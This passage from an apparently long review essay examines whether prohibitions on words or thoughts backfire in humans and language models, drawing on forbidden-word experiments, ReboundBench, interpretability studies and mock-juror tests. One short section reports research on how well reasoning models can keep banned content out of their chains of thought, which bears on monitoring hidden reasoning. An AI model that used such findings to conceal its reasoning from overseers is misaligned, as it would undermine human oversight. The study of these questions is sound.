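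This is a better test of backfire than the white bear experiment because the comparison group received no instruction about stereotypes, which shows how people would have behaved without one. The researchers also didn't ask for stereotypes in the second description, so the students who used them weren't following an instruction. Students partly complied with the instruction to avoid stereotypes while it applied, but it backfired afterwards. An interviewer who deliberately ignores one candidate's background could then treat that candidate fairly and the next one worse. But this is an early rebound result, and findings in this field have replicated inconsistently, so it would be unwise to rely on it without larger, preregistered studies.

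*How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) extended ironic process theory to speech and action. Wegner argued that monitoring for mistakes usually helps people avoid them, but makes them more likely when people are stressed, rushed or distracted. On this view, someone determined not to mention a friend's divorce will usually succeed, but is more likely to blurt it out when flustered.

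Adriaanse and colleagues (2011) studied plans to break a habit by ruling out the usual response to a situation, such as "If I am sad, I will not eat chocolate." They found that such plans could strengthen the habit, and that people did better with plans that gave them something else to do in the same situation. The chocolate plan forbids an action rather than a thought, but it still mentions chocolate, so rehearsing it probably ties sadness more closely to chocolate, much as the white bear became tied to the light switch.

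## Telling a language model not to use a word

A plan not to eat chocolate has to mention chocolate, and an instruction not to use the word "Paris" has to contain that word. If naming a forbidden thing makes the instruction fail, the failure should be easy to see in language models, because a program can check each reply for the exact word. Researchers can also run the same prompt thousands of times with and without the ban, which nobody can do with a jury.

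*Semantic Gravity Wells*, by Shailesh Rana, reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Rana gave 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious answer, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024. Some prompts are idioms with the ending missing, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". Others ask for a capital city or a chemical symbol, test everyday knowledge ("A refrigerator keeps food ___"), or leave a gap in the description of an invented scene.

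Each prompt had two versions. The first asked for a one-word answer, and the second also told the model not to use the obvious word. The model answered the second version of each prompt 16 times, which gave 40,000 answers to check.

### Semantic pressure and the failure rate

Rana writes semantic pressure, the forbidden word's probability without the ban, as P0. Calculating it takes some care, because a model can write "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", with or without a space in front, and may need several tokens to do so. For each spelling, Rana multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and then multiplied by the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count. P0 is the sum over all the spellings:

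P0 = Σ P(first token) × P(second token | first) × … × P(word ends)

P0 therefore measures condition N, and P1, the same probability after the ban, measures condition I.

Rana then fitted a curve for the chance p that an answer breaks the ban:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If P0 is 0.5, the sum in brackets is −1.57, so p is 1 / (1 + e^1.57), or about 17%.

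| Chance of the word without the ban (P0) | Chance with the ban, from the curve | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 17% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 39% | 0.57 |

The model partly complies with the ban in all three rows. Without the ban, it would use a word with a P0 of 90% nine times out of ten. The ban removes more than half of those uses, a larger share than it removes at a P0 of 10%. The steep rise in the middle column therefore doesn't mean that the ban stops working when the model is likely to use the word.

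Rana notes that individual prompts vary widely around the curve. The curve can't reach zero, so it predicts a failure rate of about 5% even for a word the model would never have used. It therefore predicts that the instruction will backfire for any word with a P0 below about 6%, but that could just be a result of the curve's shape.

The comparison with P0 probably also slightly understates how well the ban worked at high pressure. When the model wrote its answers, the software discarded the least likely tokens, which made up roughly the last 10% of the probability, but P0 includes them. Without the ban, a word with a P0 of 90% would therefore have appeared in nearly every answer sampled this way.

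### Is "backfire" the right word?

The paper's subtitle is "Why Negative Constraints Backfire", and backfiring would mean that P1 is higher than P0. Rana reports the average change for prompts grouped by semantic pressure and by whether the model's answer contained the word when the model always picked the most likely token.

| Semantic pressure | Did the answer contain the word? | Prompts | Average change in the word's probability |
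|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No | 942 | −0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Yes | 62 | +0.41 |
| 0.8 or more | No | 465 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Yes | 438 | −0.19 |

We can use the group sizes to calculate the ban's average effect at each level of pressure. At high pressure, it lowered the word's probability by (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903, or about 0.56. Since P0 in this group lies between 0.8 and 1, the ban removed between 56% and 69% of it on average. Even in the 438 failures, the word's probability fell by an average of 0.19, which was not enough to prevent the word from appearing.

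At low pressure, the ban raised the probability by about 0.007, calculated as (62 × 0.41 − 942 × 0.02) / 1,004. That is technically a backfire, but a rise of less than one percentage point. The true figure could be as low as 0.002 because the published averages are rounded.

The ban partly works when the model would otherwise be very likely to use the word, and has roughly no effect when it wouldn't, so "backfire" is the wrong word for the average effect. But the ban did backfire on some individual prompts. In the 62 low-pressure failures, the model would probably have given a different answer if the ban had not mentioned the word. The figure of +0.41 somewhat exaggerates this effect because Rana selected these prompts by their outcome, and the word tends to appear where its probability happened to be high. Rana acknowledges that this selection affects every comparison between failures and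 successes.

The ban made the word more likely in about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, or one in six (27% of failures and 13% of successes). Some of these increases are probably noise. When Rana ran the same prompt in different batches, rounding in the model's arithmetic typically changed the probabilities by 0.003, and in the worst case by 0.18. A rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.003 also counts as an increase, although nobody would notice it.

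The task also makes the banned word unusually hard to avoid. If a model has to name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris", every permitted answer is wrong or evasive. A developer who bans a word usually leaves the model many other ways to phrase its answer.

### Where the failures arise in the model

Qwen2.5-7B passes each token through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. Rana extracted a provisional prediction at each layer and found that the forbidden word becomes a likely choice only in the last few layers. The predictions also start to differ there between cases where the model avoids the word and cases where it fails to.

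In these late layers, the feed-forward parts push the model towards the obvious answer. When the prompt contains the ban, attention pushes against that word in the last three layers. Failures and successes differ most clearly in the final layer. On high-pressure prompts, its feed-forward part added 12.4 points to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. (The points are logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same for both groups of prompts. So in failures, the ban reduced the feed-forward push by a smaller amount, and attention opposed the word less strongly.

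This shows where in the model the failure happens but only partly explains why. By definition, the forbidden word ends up with a high score in a failure, so some part of the model must have added more to that score.

Rana also intervened in the calculation, which is better evidence of cause. In runs with the ban, Rana replaced the model's internal state at the point of answering with the state from a run without the ban. Replacing the state before layer 18 made no difference. When the model had avoided the word, replacing the state in the last layers raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, as expected if the late state carries the effect of the ban. When the model had used the word, the same replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely.

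That second result seems to contradict the table above, where most high-pressure failures involve a drop in probability. The likely reason is that Rana drew the prompts for this test equally from five levels of pressure. High-pressure prompts account for 70% of all failures but only a fifth of the failures in the test. Low-pressure failures, where the ban raised the word's probability, are twice as common in the test as in the full set. The intervention shows that late layers carry the effect of the ban, but the failures it tested are not representative of the full set.

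#### Priming, and a correction

An obvious explanation for the failures is priming, in which reading the forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it. If so, the model might be giving more attention to "Paris" than to "do not". Rana measured the attention to each, and in 90% of failures the forbidden word received more than the negation.

The figure for failures isn't strong evidence for priming, because the same was true of 93% of successes. Nearly every prompt shows the pattern, whether or not the ban works, so it can't explain why some bans fail.

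In the first version of the paper, which lacked that comparison, Rana classified 87.5% of failures as priming failures and concluded that naming a forbidden word primes the model to produce it. In the current version, Rana counts a failure as priming only if the ban raised the word's probability, and the share falls to 27%. In another 40% of failures, the ban reduced the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough to prevent the word, and in the remaining third the probability changed little.

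Rana lists several other errors in the first version. Its code sometimes counted the same spelling of a word twice when calculating semantic pressure, and it gave the model prompts without the usual chat formatting. The confidence intervals were too narrow because the analysis treated 16 answers to one prompt as answers to 16 different prompts. Rana reran everything with corrected code. The relationship between pressure and failure changed little (the first version gave failure rates of 9% and 46% at pressures of 0.1 and 0.9), but the new results no longer supported the claim that most failures come from priming.

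Even the 27% doesn't isolate priming, because the experiment has no condition M, a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it. Such a prompt would show how much the mention alone raises the word's probability, and how much adding "do not use" reduces that increase. Rana recommends banning a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but did not test whether this works better.

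### ReboundBench and its baseline

A second experiment seems to provide much stronger evidence of backfire. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (*Don't Think of the White Bear*, 2025) tested whether language models show the ironic effects that Wegner described in people. They built ReboundBench, a set of about 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, forbid a word, and then continue with distracting text. One prompt consists of a request for a text about farm animals, the instruction "Do not mention sheep", and then a remark that people often raise cows and pigs for food.

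The distracting text ranged from 0 to 1,024 tokens and was either related content, grammatical filler with little meaning, or repetition of what the prompt had already said. Mann and colleagues measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next, without having the models write a reply. They tested nine models that anyone can download, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

They conclude that models become more likely to mention something after being told not to. The effect was largest with related content and smallest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was an outlier, scoring 0.09 on a measure of total rebound with related content, while the other eight models scored between 1.7 and 4.3.

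The conclusion depends on what "more likely" means. The main score is:

rebound = log₂ P(word after this much text) − average log₂ P(word after the longest texts)

A score of 1 means the word is twice as likely as it is after the longest distractors, and a score of 2 means it is four times as likely. Mann and colleagues assume that the ban has worn off by the end of a long distractor, so they treat the word's probability there as its natural level. But those prompts still contain the ban. They also contain up to a thousand tokens of other text, which can make the word unlikely just because the text is now about something else.

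Suppose a prompt about farm animals gives "sheep" a 10% chance of being the next word with no ban, 2% just after the ban, and 0.1% after a long passage about something else. The score would be log₂(2 / 0.1), or about 4.3, which counts as a large rebound even though the ban cut the word's probability by four-fifths. The score compares two versions of I and leaves out N, so it can't distinguish a backfire from a successful ban.

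Mann and colleagues created matching prompts without the ban and defined a second score that uses them. Results for that score would have answered the question, but the researchers report none.

The comparison with human thought suppression has problems too. Ironic process theory predicts that people have more unwanted thoughts under heavier mental load. Mann and colleagues treat the amount of distracting text as load and say that rebound grows with longer distractors. Their detailed results show nearly the reverse. In the eight models with a clear rebound, the score fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors, and the paper defines the score so that it averages zero at the longest. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, also had no training in following instructions, so they were unlikely to treat "do not mention" as a command.

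GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore hard to interpret. Mann and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic data made the model different. It may be better at following bans, but the score can't show that it is, or that the other models are worse.

### When the model has other words to choose from

The Taboo experiment in *Don't Say It!* included GPT-OSS-20B and had the baseline that ReboundBench's main score lacks. The models described the words on 194 Italian game cards, first without being told which words each card forbade, and then with an instruction to avoid those words and any others with the same root. The baseline failure rate was high because the forbidden words are the most obvious ones to use in a description.

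| Model | Broke the rules without the ban (N) | Broke the rules with the ban (I) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66% | 9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, answering directly | 75% | 28% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning first | 66–75% | 3% | about 0.96 |

None of these results looks like a backfire. Google's Gemma-3-4B is smaller than Rana's Qwen model but complied much better. The most important of the many differences between the two tasks is probably that a Taboo player can rephrase to avoid a forbidden word, while Rana's model had to fill a gap with a single word.

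When GPT-OSS-20B could write out its reasoning before answering, it stopped using the forbidden words themselves, and its few remaining mistakes involved related forms of those words.

People showed a similar pattern. Eight volunteers described cards under the same rules, and they avoided the forbidden words and related forms in 82% of their spontaneous descriptions and 97.5% of those they had time to think about. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 40 descriptions, but GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning, at 97%, did about as well as people who took their time.

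People guessed the right word from only 23% of the models' descriptions when the models relied on the instruction, but from 38% when software blocked the forbidden tokens during generation instead. A model that only has the instruction may be too cautious and say too little.

### Newer models and longer lists of rules

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested fifteen larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were asked to write short texts that followed one to twelve rules at a time, and a program checked each rule. The rules came from 36 types, one of which banned a particular word.

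When the word ban was the only rule, the models followed it 98% of the time on average, and even Grok 4.1, one of the weakest models overall, matched that figure. When they had at least eight rules, the models followed the ban 87% of the time. Compliance with most other rules fell far more. With eight rules, the models followed the average rule 41% of the time and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of cases.

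These figures suggest that the failures Rana found are much rarer in newer models, but they don't prove it. Vasileva doesn't report how often the models would have used the forbidden words without the ban, so we can't calculate what share of uses the ban prevented. If a model has a 3% chance of using some word in a short essay on renewable energy, the word would be absent 97% of the time without a ban, so keeping it out 98% of the time is little improvement. A fair comparison with the Qwen model would need words that the newer models would be very likely to use without a ban.

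Vasileva also gave the models some rules that contradicted each other. When told to include certain numbers as digits but also to use no digits, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and the request in none. But when told to avoid a letter and also include a word containing it, they usually included the word and never avoided the letter. Models don't seem to have a general tendency to do what a prompt forbids.

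A ban on something the models tend to use is a harder test. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked models to write essays of about 1,000 words and counted the em dashes, the long dashes that many readers regard as a sign of AI writing. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words with no style instructions and 3.9 when told not to use them, a drop of 63%. DeepSeek V3's rate fell by 77%, from 7.0 to 1.6.

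Freeburg also told GPT-4.1 to write flowing prose with no headings, lists or other formatting, without mentioning dashes. This only brought the rate down to 9.1. Naming the dash worked much better, which is the opposite of what the priming account would predict. But the instruction that didn't name it was about formatting in general, so it wasn't a real attempt to get rid of dashes by other means.

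A rate of 3.9 is close to the average of 3.2 in the published essays that Freeburg used for comparison, so it might satisfy a user who wanted more natural prose. A user who wanted no dashes would still have to delete about four from every essay. Partial compliance is often enough when the instruction concerns style, but not when a word must never appear.

Evidence from models in everyday use is scarcer. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) deployed a chatbot called Lita, built on Qwen3-Next-80B, among nine colleagues at a Japanese company for about a month. Its instructions prohibited poetic language, and nine banned expressions appeared in about 1% of the texts it wrote under the ban, compared with 17.4% of those written without the ban. The chatbot broke a ban on ellipses more often, using them in 13% of the texts where they were forbidden.

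That comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because the ban covered Lita's chat messages but not the notes it kept about itself. Notes about one's own growth tend to be more poetic than messages to a colleague, so some of the difference would probably have existed without the ban. The ellipses are more informative because they show that a model can follow one part of an instruction closely while often ignoring another.

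### Reasoning and answers

Models that reason before answering can be told to avoid a word in their reasoning or in their answer. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen et al., 2026) found that models follow such instructions far less often in their reasoning. When told, for example, to reason about a genetics problem without mentioning the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that none of the leading models in the same research complied more than about 15% of the time.

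A model can therefore leave the forbidden word out of its answer after using it many times in its reasoning. It may also still represent the idea when the word is absent from the text, since Ramnauth and Scassellati could detect forbidden concepts in a model's activations.

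## What happens inside a model told not to think about something

A model can leave a forbidden word out of its answer while the idea stays active in its internal calculations, and some researchers suspect that this is why prohibitions fail. Mann and colleagues, for example, write that a model has to activate a concept in order to suppress it, which may bring the concept back instead of keeping it out. To show that prohibitions have to backfire, and don't just sometimes do so, the argument needs three premises:

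1. To obey "do not mention sheep", a model has to represent sheep.
2. Representing sheep makes them more likely to appear in the reply.
3. This push is stronger than whatever the instruction does to hold the word back.

If all three are true, the model will mention sheep more often than if nobody had brought them up.

The first premise is ambiguous about when the concept is active. A model processes the word "sheep" when it reads the instruction, but the argument holds only if the concept is also active later, while the model is writing its reply. Researchers have tested this by measuring activations during the reply.

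### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine of Anthropic's Claude models to copy a sentence. The prompt also told the model either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing the sentence. The copied sentence should be the same in both cases, so any effect of the instruction would have to appear in the model's activations.

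To find a pattern of numbers that stands for aquariums, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just as it was about to answer "Tell me about aquariums", then subtracted the average for other words. He then measured how closely the activations on each token of the copied sentence matched this pattern (their cosine similarity), using the patterns for unrelated words as a baseline.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but in most models the representation stayed above baseline even under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions usually opened in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, which determines the next token. Lindsey calls this kind of representation "silent". In the Claude 3 models, it was still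 above baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey calls a "motor impulse" to say the word.

When the prompt contained only a remark, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", switching between positive and negative wording made much less difference than it did in an instruction, or none. So the models were not just reacting to the word "don't".

Lindsey's explanation for the leftover activity is that some parts of the attention mechanism probably draw on earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, and so carry a trace of any word in the prompt into the reply. An instruction might mark a word as worth more attention if it says to think about the word, or less if it says not to.

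The baseline of unrelated words doesn't show how active "aquariums" would have been if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, an independent replication on a Google model, added a prompt that didn't mention the concept. For 8 concepts and 16 sentences, it also used a second AI model to translate the activations into English descriptions. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100.

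| Instruction while copying | Average score | Average of the highest score in each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

When Gemma was told to think about blood while copying a sentence about a sunset, the description produced from one token referred to a "literary meditation on blood and mortality". When it was told not to think about blood, the description from the same token was of a sentence-completion exercise, which is what the task was. The forbidden concept was only slightly more active than when the prompt didn't mention it.

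*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports a similar result for 14 models with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). When told not to think about a concept, the models represented it at a level near the baseline, often slightly above it. Larger models were not clearly better at separating the two instructions. Because even the smallest could separate them, the researchers think a simple mechanism like the one Lindsey describes is a more likely explanation than the model being aware of its own thoughts.

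These results count against the first premise, but not decisively, because a model copying a sentence about a sunset has no occasion to mention blood and so doesn't need to keep track of the concept to avoid it. In four of 2,500 cases, the sentence did contain the forbidden idea, and Gemma had something to avoid. Told not to think about bread, it turned "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" into "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." It must have represented bread in some form to remove it, but the replication's measurements don't include these four cases because the copies weren't exact.

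### Reading which words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying task with a different tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic, as does Lindsey, who supervised their project, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model is ready to say. A small change to the activations at one layer alters the scores that the model gives to possible tokens, both at that position and later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that describes how such small changes carry through a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand ordinary passages, because in any single passage the effect of a concept depends on what the model happens to be writing. They then applied the average, J, to an activation h:

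lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J × h estimates what the activation contributes to the end of the calculation. The norm step rescales this, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce.

For example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the list in several layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In the last few layers, the top entry changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

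The lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's invitation. He reproduced the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He was surprised that telling a model to think or not to think about something works at all, and says he has no good explanation of how it does.

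In the main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about a concept, told it to ignore the concept, or gave it no instruction. They counted a trial as positive if the concept reached the top of the list at any layer, on any token of the copied text. Almost no trials were positive without an instruction. A substantial share were positive when the model was told to think about the concept, and far fewer, but still some, when it was told to ignore it.

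They compare this with the white bear effect, which they describe as people having a thought more often when told to suppress it than when told nothing. But the 1987 white bear experiment had no group that was told nothing. In the model, the concept's name alone could also explain the difference, since it appeared in the "ignore" prompt but not in the prompt with no instruction.

#### "Ignore" and "don't think"

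An appendix to the paper addresses this with two further conditions. In one, the prompt named the concept without attaching any instruction, and in the other it forbade the thought outright. Each condition had between five and eight phrasings. These are the results for the tasks in which the model had to hold a category or a sum in mind:

| Condition | Typical wording | How often the concept topped the list |
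|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Most often |
| Bare mention | X appears, with no instruction | On most trials, only modestly less than focus |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention, in every model |
| No instruction | X does not appear | Almost never |

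A test of whether forbidding a thought activates it needs a control prompt that only mentions the concept, because the prompt that forbids the thought also names it. In the terms used for jurors, the bare mention is condition M and the prompt without the concept is N. The share removed was roughly 0 for "don't think" and clearly above 0 for "ignore". Neither instruction backfired by this measure, and nearly all the activation came from naming the concept.

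Small changes in wording can make a large difference. In a third task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to count the characters in each line. The instructions to focus ranged from "count the characters" to "figure out the column number". Between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the list were correct, depending on the phrasing.

It is too early to conclude that "ignore" generally keeps a concept less active than "don't think" does. The other replication tested the same kinds of wording on its 14 models with Lindsey's method and found that they gave no more control than his original prompts. The two methods may disagree because a concept that appears only once, on one token in one layer, counts fully in Gurnee and colleagues' main measure but hardly changes an average over the whole sentence. The Gemma scores fit this explanation, since the forbidden concept averaged 1.2 but peaked at 10.3. Also,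 "X is irrelevant to this task" doesn't forbid anything, so a model could treat it as a statement of fact and process X no further.

### Probes that detect the forbidden concept

Ramnauth and Scassellati used linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe is a simple formula that takes a model's activations and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a concept is present. They trained the probes on sentences that did or did not involve each of 17 concepts, such as knives, fraud or white bears, and then applied them to the prompts from their leakage experiment.

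They report an ordering in which the concept is easiest to detect when the prompt asks for it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbids it, and much harder when the prompt leaves it out. These scores come from the tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Concept absent | "Do not mention white bear" | "Include white bear in the description" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
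| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The first row suggests that most of the difference comes from the probe recognising the words "white bear". At layer 0 the model has barely started to process the text, yet the probe already gives 0.80 for both prompts that name the concept. High scores in later layers may partly reflect the same thing, so they don't show that the idea is active while the model writes about the Arctic.

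Ramnauth and Scassellati tried to rule out the effect of naming the concept by using prohibitions that only describe it, such as a ban on alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over the layers, the score was 0.55 with these prohibitions, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the prompt asked for it. The scores fell in the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. This rules out the exact words as the only cause, but the description is still about a polar bear, and a good probe ought to detect that.

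Measuring only the last token of the prompt did give the ban a higher score in an early layer than the request to include the concept (0.67 against 0.37 in layer 3). But the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so the last token is much closer to the name in the ban. That could explain the higher score without a white bear effect.

Ramnauth and Scassellati say they did not consistently find the strong white bear effect, in which a forbidden concept would be easier to detect than a requested one. A few attention heads (the units that make up each layer's attention part) attended more to the concept when it was forbidden, but on average attention to it was slightly lower. They also call their evidence correlational, because the probes detect a concept without showing what the model does with it.

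### Does an active concept push its way into the reply?

Gurnee and colleagues have some causal evidence. They gave the model a sentence that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Then they asked it to name either the country or a country that the sentence was not describing. They used 63 items on which the model normally did both well, and removed the lens's direction for the implied concept (France in this example) from the activations.

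The effect depended on where they removed it:

- **In later layers**, roughly 75% to 92% of the way through the model, the model became less likely to say "France" under either question.
- **In earlier layers**, roughly 38% to 54% of the way through, the model could still name France when asked to. But when it had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often.

Removing a different concept of the same kind had a smaller effect on these errors, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. The fivefold increase started from a low level because the researchers chose items on which the model gave the forbidden answer at most 15% of the time.

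This is the best evidence for the first premise, because the model seems to need a representation of France to avoid saying "France". But the same result undermines the second premise. Removing the representation from the earlier layers made the word more likely, which wouldn't have happened if representing a concept always pushed the model towards saying it. The second premise holds for the later layers, where the representation looks more like an intention to say the word.

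A concept can also be readable in the activations without being in a form that affects what the model says. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced parts of the representation of its choice with the matching parts from another item. They divided each representation into the part that the lens's directions could express, about 6% or 7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the rest did so in 5%. A linear probe could pick up either part, so a high probe score is weak evidence that the concept is about to affect the reply.

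If active concepts leaked into replies, we would expect an assistant that can't mention white bears to drift towards seals and ice. Ramnauth and Scassellati's similarity scores for replies show a small drift of this kind, but a ban on something unrelated produced a larger one, which is hard to explain if the forbidden concept was causing the drift. Users may even want some drift. When the model could not mention self-harm, for example, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

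They also report that the ban reduced explicit mentions to zero, but they had left out the replies that named the concept. The results for the ban include 375 of 408 replies. If the other 33 all named the concept, the model named it in about 8% of replies despite the ban, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention it. The ban would then have prevented only about a fifth of the mentions, but it wouldn't have backfired.

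The third premise, that the push towards the word outweighs the instruction against it, has to be tested on what models write. In most of the experiments on forbidden words, the instruction had the stronger effect. Rana's ban made the word more likely on about one prompt in six, so the premise is sometimes true, but it isn't true in general. The argument therefore doesn't establish that prohibitions have to backfire.

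### How far the comparison with Wegner goes

In ironic process theory, a monitoring process checks for the unwanted thought while an operating process looks for something else to think about. The earlier-layer representation of France is the closest thing to a monitor in these experiments, because it represents the forbidden answer and helps the model avoid it. But Wegner's monitor also makes the thought easier to call to mind, and nobody has shown that this representation does the same. A forbidden word can also be active simply because it is in the prompt, since mentioning it without an instruction to avoid it activates it about as much.

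Gurnee and colleagues found another possible sign of monitoring. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to think about each of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" appeared near the top of the lens's list in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the same things. In the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%.

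"Damn" might be a response to the instruction itself rather than a sign that the model detected its failure to follow it. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with. Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative for a similar reason.

Nobody has demonstrated that models have a counterpart to the operating process, the search for distractions. A person avoiding the white bear has to find something else to think about, while a model copying a sentence already has another task. There is also no evidence in models for Wegner's most distinctive claim, that mental load weakens this search but leaves the monitor running. Models do seem to have some limit on what they can hold at once. When Sonnet 4.5 had to do a sum silently while copying, the answer appeared near the top of the list in 95% of trials, but in only 72% when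 the model also had to concentrate on a concept. None of these experiments combined such a load with an instruction not to think about something.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired much of Gurnee and colleagues' work, are enthusiastic about the findings. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues give a more general reason for caution: language models largely lack the loops of self-sustaining activity that keep a thought going in the brain. The thought of a white bear can return while someone sits in silence, but a model's activations change only when it processes another token.

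None of these experiments has shown a counterpart to rebound either, because the instruction was still in the prompt when the researchers took their measurements. To test for rebound, they would have to lift the ban and compare the model with one that had never received it.

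## Telling a language model to ignore information it has read

A ban on the word "Paris" restricts what a model writes. A model can also be told, as jurors are, to give no weight to information in its prompt. This comes up in ordinary use, for example when a company asks a model to grade a report and ignore an earlier draft's grade that is still in the prompt.

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model is given inadmissible evidence and told to disregard it. The closest legal studies used models as mock jurors but tested other things. The obvious experiment would be to run Engel and colleagues' wiretap case on models in conditions N, M and I.

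### Models as mock jurors

The order in which a court hears the evidence shouldn't affect the verdict. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether order affects the judgments of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They used six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence, and asked the models to rate guilt from 1 to 10. An earlier study had given the same cases to Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople.

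| Who rated the cases | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

Like the people, both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, though the effect was much smaller in the newer model. Bessis and colleagues then tried three other system prompts. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and the third to be ready to justify its rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it.

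None of these prompts included an instruction to ignore anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether such instructions work. But they show that asking a model for better judgment can make a bias worse.

*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) tested something closer to what a judge would tell jurors to ignore. It repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, varying the defendant's race and other details. Like the human participants, the models were biased against White defendants. The study was designed to find which details swayed the models, not to test an instruction to disregard race, so it doesn't show how much of the bias such an instruction would remove.

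The choice of measure would matter in such a test. In the same study, the models put the probability of guilt higher on average than people did (64% compared with 59%), but they voted guilty in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. An instruction could therefore lower the models' ratings considerably but hardly change their verdicts, because most verdicts were already "not guilty".

Even a good experiment of this kind would measure how models behave, not how jurors do. For *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four confessions were, from 0 to 10. They then had models answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, income, education and politics. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 2.5 points, Gemini 2.5's by 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3.4. Someone who guessed the human average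 every time would have been off by only 2.0. Claude mostly rated the confessions as less incriminating than people did, while Gemini tended to rate them as more incriminating.

### Ignoring a number

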